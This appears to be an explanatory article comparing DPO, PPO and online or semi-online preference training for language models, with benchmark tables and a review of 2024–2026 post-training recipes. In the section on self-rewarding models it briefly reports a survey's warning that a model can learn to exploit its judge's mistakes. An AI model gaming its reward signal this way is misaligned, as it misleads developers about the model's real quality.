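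The gap was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data. When GPT-4 compared responses from PPO and DPO, it preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%. PPO also beat DPO with repeated rounds, by 36% to 28%.

The largest differences were on programming contest problems. The table shows the percentage of problems Code Llama 34B solved, with five attempts per problem on APPS and, on CodeContests, ten submissions per problem drawn from 1,000 samples.

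| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | – | – | 0.0 |
| DPO, repeated rounds | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After one epoch of DPO on CodeContests, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code and scored zero. This looks more like a failed training run than the best DPO can do, especially since CodeDPO later improved code models by adding a likelihood term. Still, it shows that ordinary DPO can fail badly on a hard task even when the labels are nearly perfect.

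PPO also needed careful tuning. With a basic setup, it lowered the introductory APPS score from 38.6 to 18.0, well below the result of repeated DPO. Larger batches, rescaled advantages and a slowly updated reference model raised the score to 44.4. The paper's abstract says that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases, but the 7B model scored 29.4 with PPO and 30.0 with SFT alone. These results are strong evidence for well-tuned PPO on a large model. A developer with no PPO experience may get worse results from it than from DPO.

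### Separating the data from the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured how much each part of preference training contributes. They started from the 13B Tülu 2 model after SFT, which averaged 56.8 on their tests, and changed one part at a time.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 → 62.2 |
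| 13B to 70B reward model, with PPO | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| More mathematics and code prompts, with PPO | 62.8 → 62.4 |

The dataset mattered far more than the algorithm. UltraFeedback was the best dataset. The worst was a set of conversations rated by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, mainly because training on it made the model much less safe.

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets used for both methods, by an average of 0.7 points. Its largest gain was 2.9 points in coding, but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness. Its average safety gain of 2.3 points comes from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe on average.

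A larger reward model helped mainly with mathematics, raising the GSM8K score from 53 to 58. When Ivison and colleagues also used GSM8K's training questions as prompts, the score reached 62, compared with 46 for the SFT model. PPO's ability to use unlabelled prompts is therefore an advantage when a developer wants to improve one skill and has a good reward model for it.

For general chat, PPO's gain of about one point may not justify its extra cost. Meta, for example, chose DPO over PPO for Llama 3. However, the two algorithms learned from the same human or AI preferences here, so the comparison does not cover tasks where a program can check each new answer.

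### Why fresh responses help

PPO and DPO differ in both their losses and the source of the responses they train on. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the response source by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They used a large preference model in place of human judges to label four existing datasets. The offline runs trained the language model directly on these labels. The online runs used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then ranked new responses as the language model generated them.

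Online training generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. This could be because online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them offline. Performance barely improved on three of the datasets, although the new model had the same pairs and labels as the online one. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did not reduce performance.

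Training on better responses did not close the gap between offline and online methods either. A model trained offline on pairs written entirely by the final online model improved only slightly on the SFT model. Offline models ranked the stored pairs more accurately than online models (60% to 70%, compared with about 50%), but they wrote worse responses.

The gap between online and offline training seems to come from when the response pairs are generated. Training on responses the current model has just written can correct its current mistakes, while a stored pair may concern a mistake the model no longer makes. Offline training improved most when it used responses close to those of the starting model. Most of these experiments used models with only 770 million parameters, but the gap persisted in larger ones.

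Later work supports training a model on its own responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that DPO with new batches sampled from the current model can need far less data than any method that samples only from the starting model. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, EuroLLM 9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs written by the smaller Aya 3B, and often gained nothing. Pairs from its own responses worked much better. However, delta learning shows that responses from other models can also work.

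*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on experiments in which a key advantage of repeated DPO was the separate preference model that labels the new pairs. Zhang's method trains such a model, then transfers what it has learned to the language model offline. The method performed about as well as repeated DPO and took about 42% less training time. This result is hard to reconcile with that of Tang and colleagues, whose shuffled data also had labels from a preference model. Zhang's method may benefit from using the preference model's probabilities, which show how close each comparison is, instead of a simple win or loss.

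### Models that judge their own responses

Each round of DPO needs a new set of labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model generate these labels itself. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times from 0 to 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair.

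The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% after SFT to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second, and the model also became better at judging responses. These win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers could account for part of the rise. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. A model that cannot solve a problem will often fail to recognise the right solution, so training on its own labels helps little with these tasks.

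Another weakness is that the training improves the responses but does not directly train the judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that the model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. It describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgements, and DPO on these evaluations trains it to judge better as well as answer better.

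### Semi-online DPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model needs to write new responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one copy of the model generating responses and another learning from them. After every s updates, they copied the new weights to the generator. With s = 1, training is fully online. Offline DPO never updates the generator, so all its preference pairs come from the starting model.

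The researchers trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model ranked the responses. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
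| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 |

In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps matched the performance of fully online training. In chat, training was unstable at that interval, but updating every 5 or 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating every step. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, so most of the advantage over offline DPO came from the fresh responses, not from switching to a reinforcement learning loss.

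Semi-online DPO is also easier to run efficiently. The generator can answer all the prompts for the next s updates in parallel without waiting for new weights, and each training step needs only two responses per prompt instead of GRPO's whole group.

Online DPO on chat alone lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3, with a score of 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2. The mathematics runs also made the model's output much less varied. Some DPO runs diverged suddenly, and Lanchantin and colleagues made this less likely by changing an optimiser setting. Adding a likelihood term did not help, apparently because the probability of the chosen responses did not fall much when the pairs were freshly generated. They tested only one starting model, so the best value of s for other models is unknown.

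### Generating fewer pairs

The model may learn little from most of the newly generated pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), therefore try to choose useful prompts before the model answers them. Earlier methods generated responses to every prompt and then kept the pairs with the widest reward gap. This saves training time, but the model still has to answer every prompt, and it may already rank the kept pairs correctly.

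The DOTA method estimates how much training on a pair of responses would change the model. Calculating the exact size of a pair's gradient requires both the model being trained and the reference model. In online training these two models can stay close together, so DOTA leaves out the reference model and compares the two responses' log-probabilities under the current model alone. It uses this measure, called preference perplexity, to choose which prompts to answer next.

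DOTA cut the total computation for generation and training to about a third, with no loss of performance across 13 tests. The experiments used Llama 3 8B and two smaller Qwen3 models. This saving makes repeated DPO more practical for small groups, although they still need a reliable reward model.

### Comparisons from 2026

No single method has come out best in recent direct comparisons. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K with the same software and data. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. On the harder MATH test, the five methods Li compared scored within about half a point of one another. Much of the GSM8K difference may therefore come from learning the expected answer format rather than from better reasoning.

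At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 83.9% and SFT 76.4%, but the study includes no online runs at that size. Two other online methods did much worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, so training online does not guarantee a better result. Li also tested 19 alternatives to the standard DPO loss, and none was significantly better. Improving the data seems more useful than changing the loss.

DPO can outperform online reinforcement learning when the model rarely produces the desired behaviour by itself. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models to follow a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned earlier. DPO produced large gains, and GRPO produced small ones. The starting model seldom gave the answer from the text, so GRPO had few good responses to reward, whereas the DPO pairs contained that answer from the start.

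Smaller studies also favour DPO, though less convincingly. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent succeeded on 21% of tasks with a planner trained by DPO and 18% with one trained by GRPO. The counts of unsolved tasks were 175 and 166, a difference that could easily be chance. *StatLLaMA* (2026), on a small model for statistics, reports that GRPO was unstable and complex to use, and uses DPO instead.

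Before choosing a method, a developer should sample the starting model several times on each task. If it almost never succeeds, SFT or DPO on better responses from another source is a sensible first step. If it succeeds sometimes and a program can check the answers, online training has a clear advantage. For tone, format and general helpfulness, DPO is often enough, and a few rounds with fresh pairs are worth trying before a full reinforcement learning run. Olmo 3 and InternVL3.5 reached higher final scores with both stages, which suggests that the methods combine well.

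### Changes in training recipes

Leading developers have moved towards much more reinforcement learning, a change Lambert traces through openly described models. In 2024, recipes such as those of Llama 3 and Tülu 3 included a separate preference-training stage, usually using DPO. In January 2025, the DeepSeek-R1 recipe centred on large-scale reinforcement learning and used SFT mainly to prepare for it and to consolidate its results.

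In 2026, developers began to train many specialist models and combine them into one. Xiaomi introduced a method for this, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek later used it for V4, and Nvidia used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to Interconnects' June 2026 podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, developers first train separate teachers for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A general model then writes its own responses, and at every token, training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher.

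On-policy distillation from several teachers avoids some of the conflicts that arise when one run has to improve several skills, and it lets different teams work on different teachers. Like online DPO, it trains the model on its own current responses. But it provides a signal for every token, while a preference pair only indicates which of two whole responses is better.

Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says in the podcast that DPO "starts to disappear" from the leading recipes with DeepSeek-R1. Most developers now include preferences in the reward during reinforcement learning instead. The podcast's summaries of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 also list SFT and reinforcement learning but no DPO stage. However, Lambert was unsure in the podcast whether a recipe built around reinforcement learning is useful for models the size of Olmo 3, with roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters. Some developers outside the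 largest laboratories still use DPO or its online form, as with Ministral 3 and Apertus 1.5, both from 2026.

Public reports show little of what closed laboratories do. Lambert names the latest GPT models among those that combine specialists, and cites an estimate that post-training grew from 5% to 55% of the combined computing of OpenAI and Anthropic between early 2024 and late 2026. Neither point shows which losses these companies use or whether they still use DPO to train their specialists. The decline of DPO is therefore well documented only for models whose developers publish their recipes.
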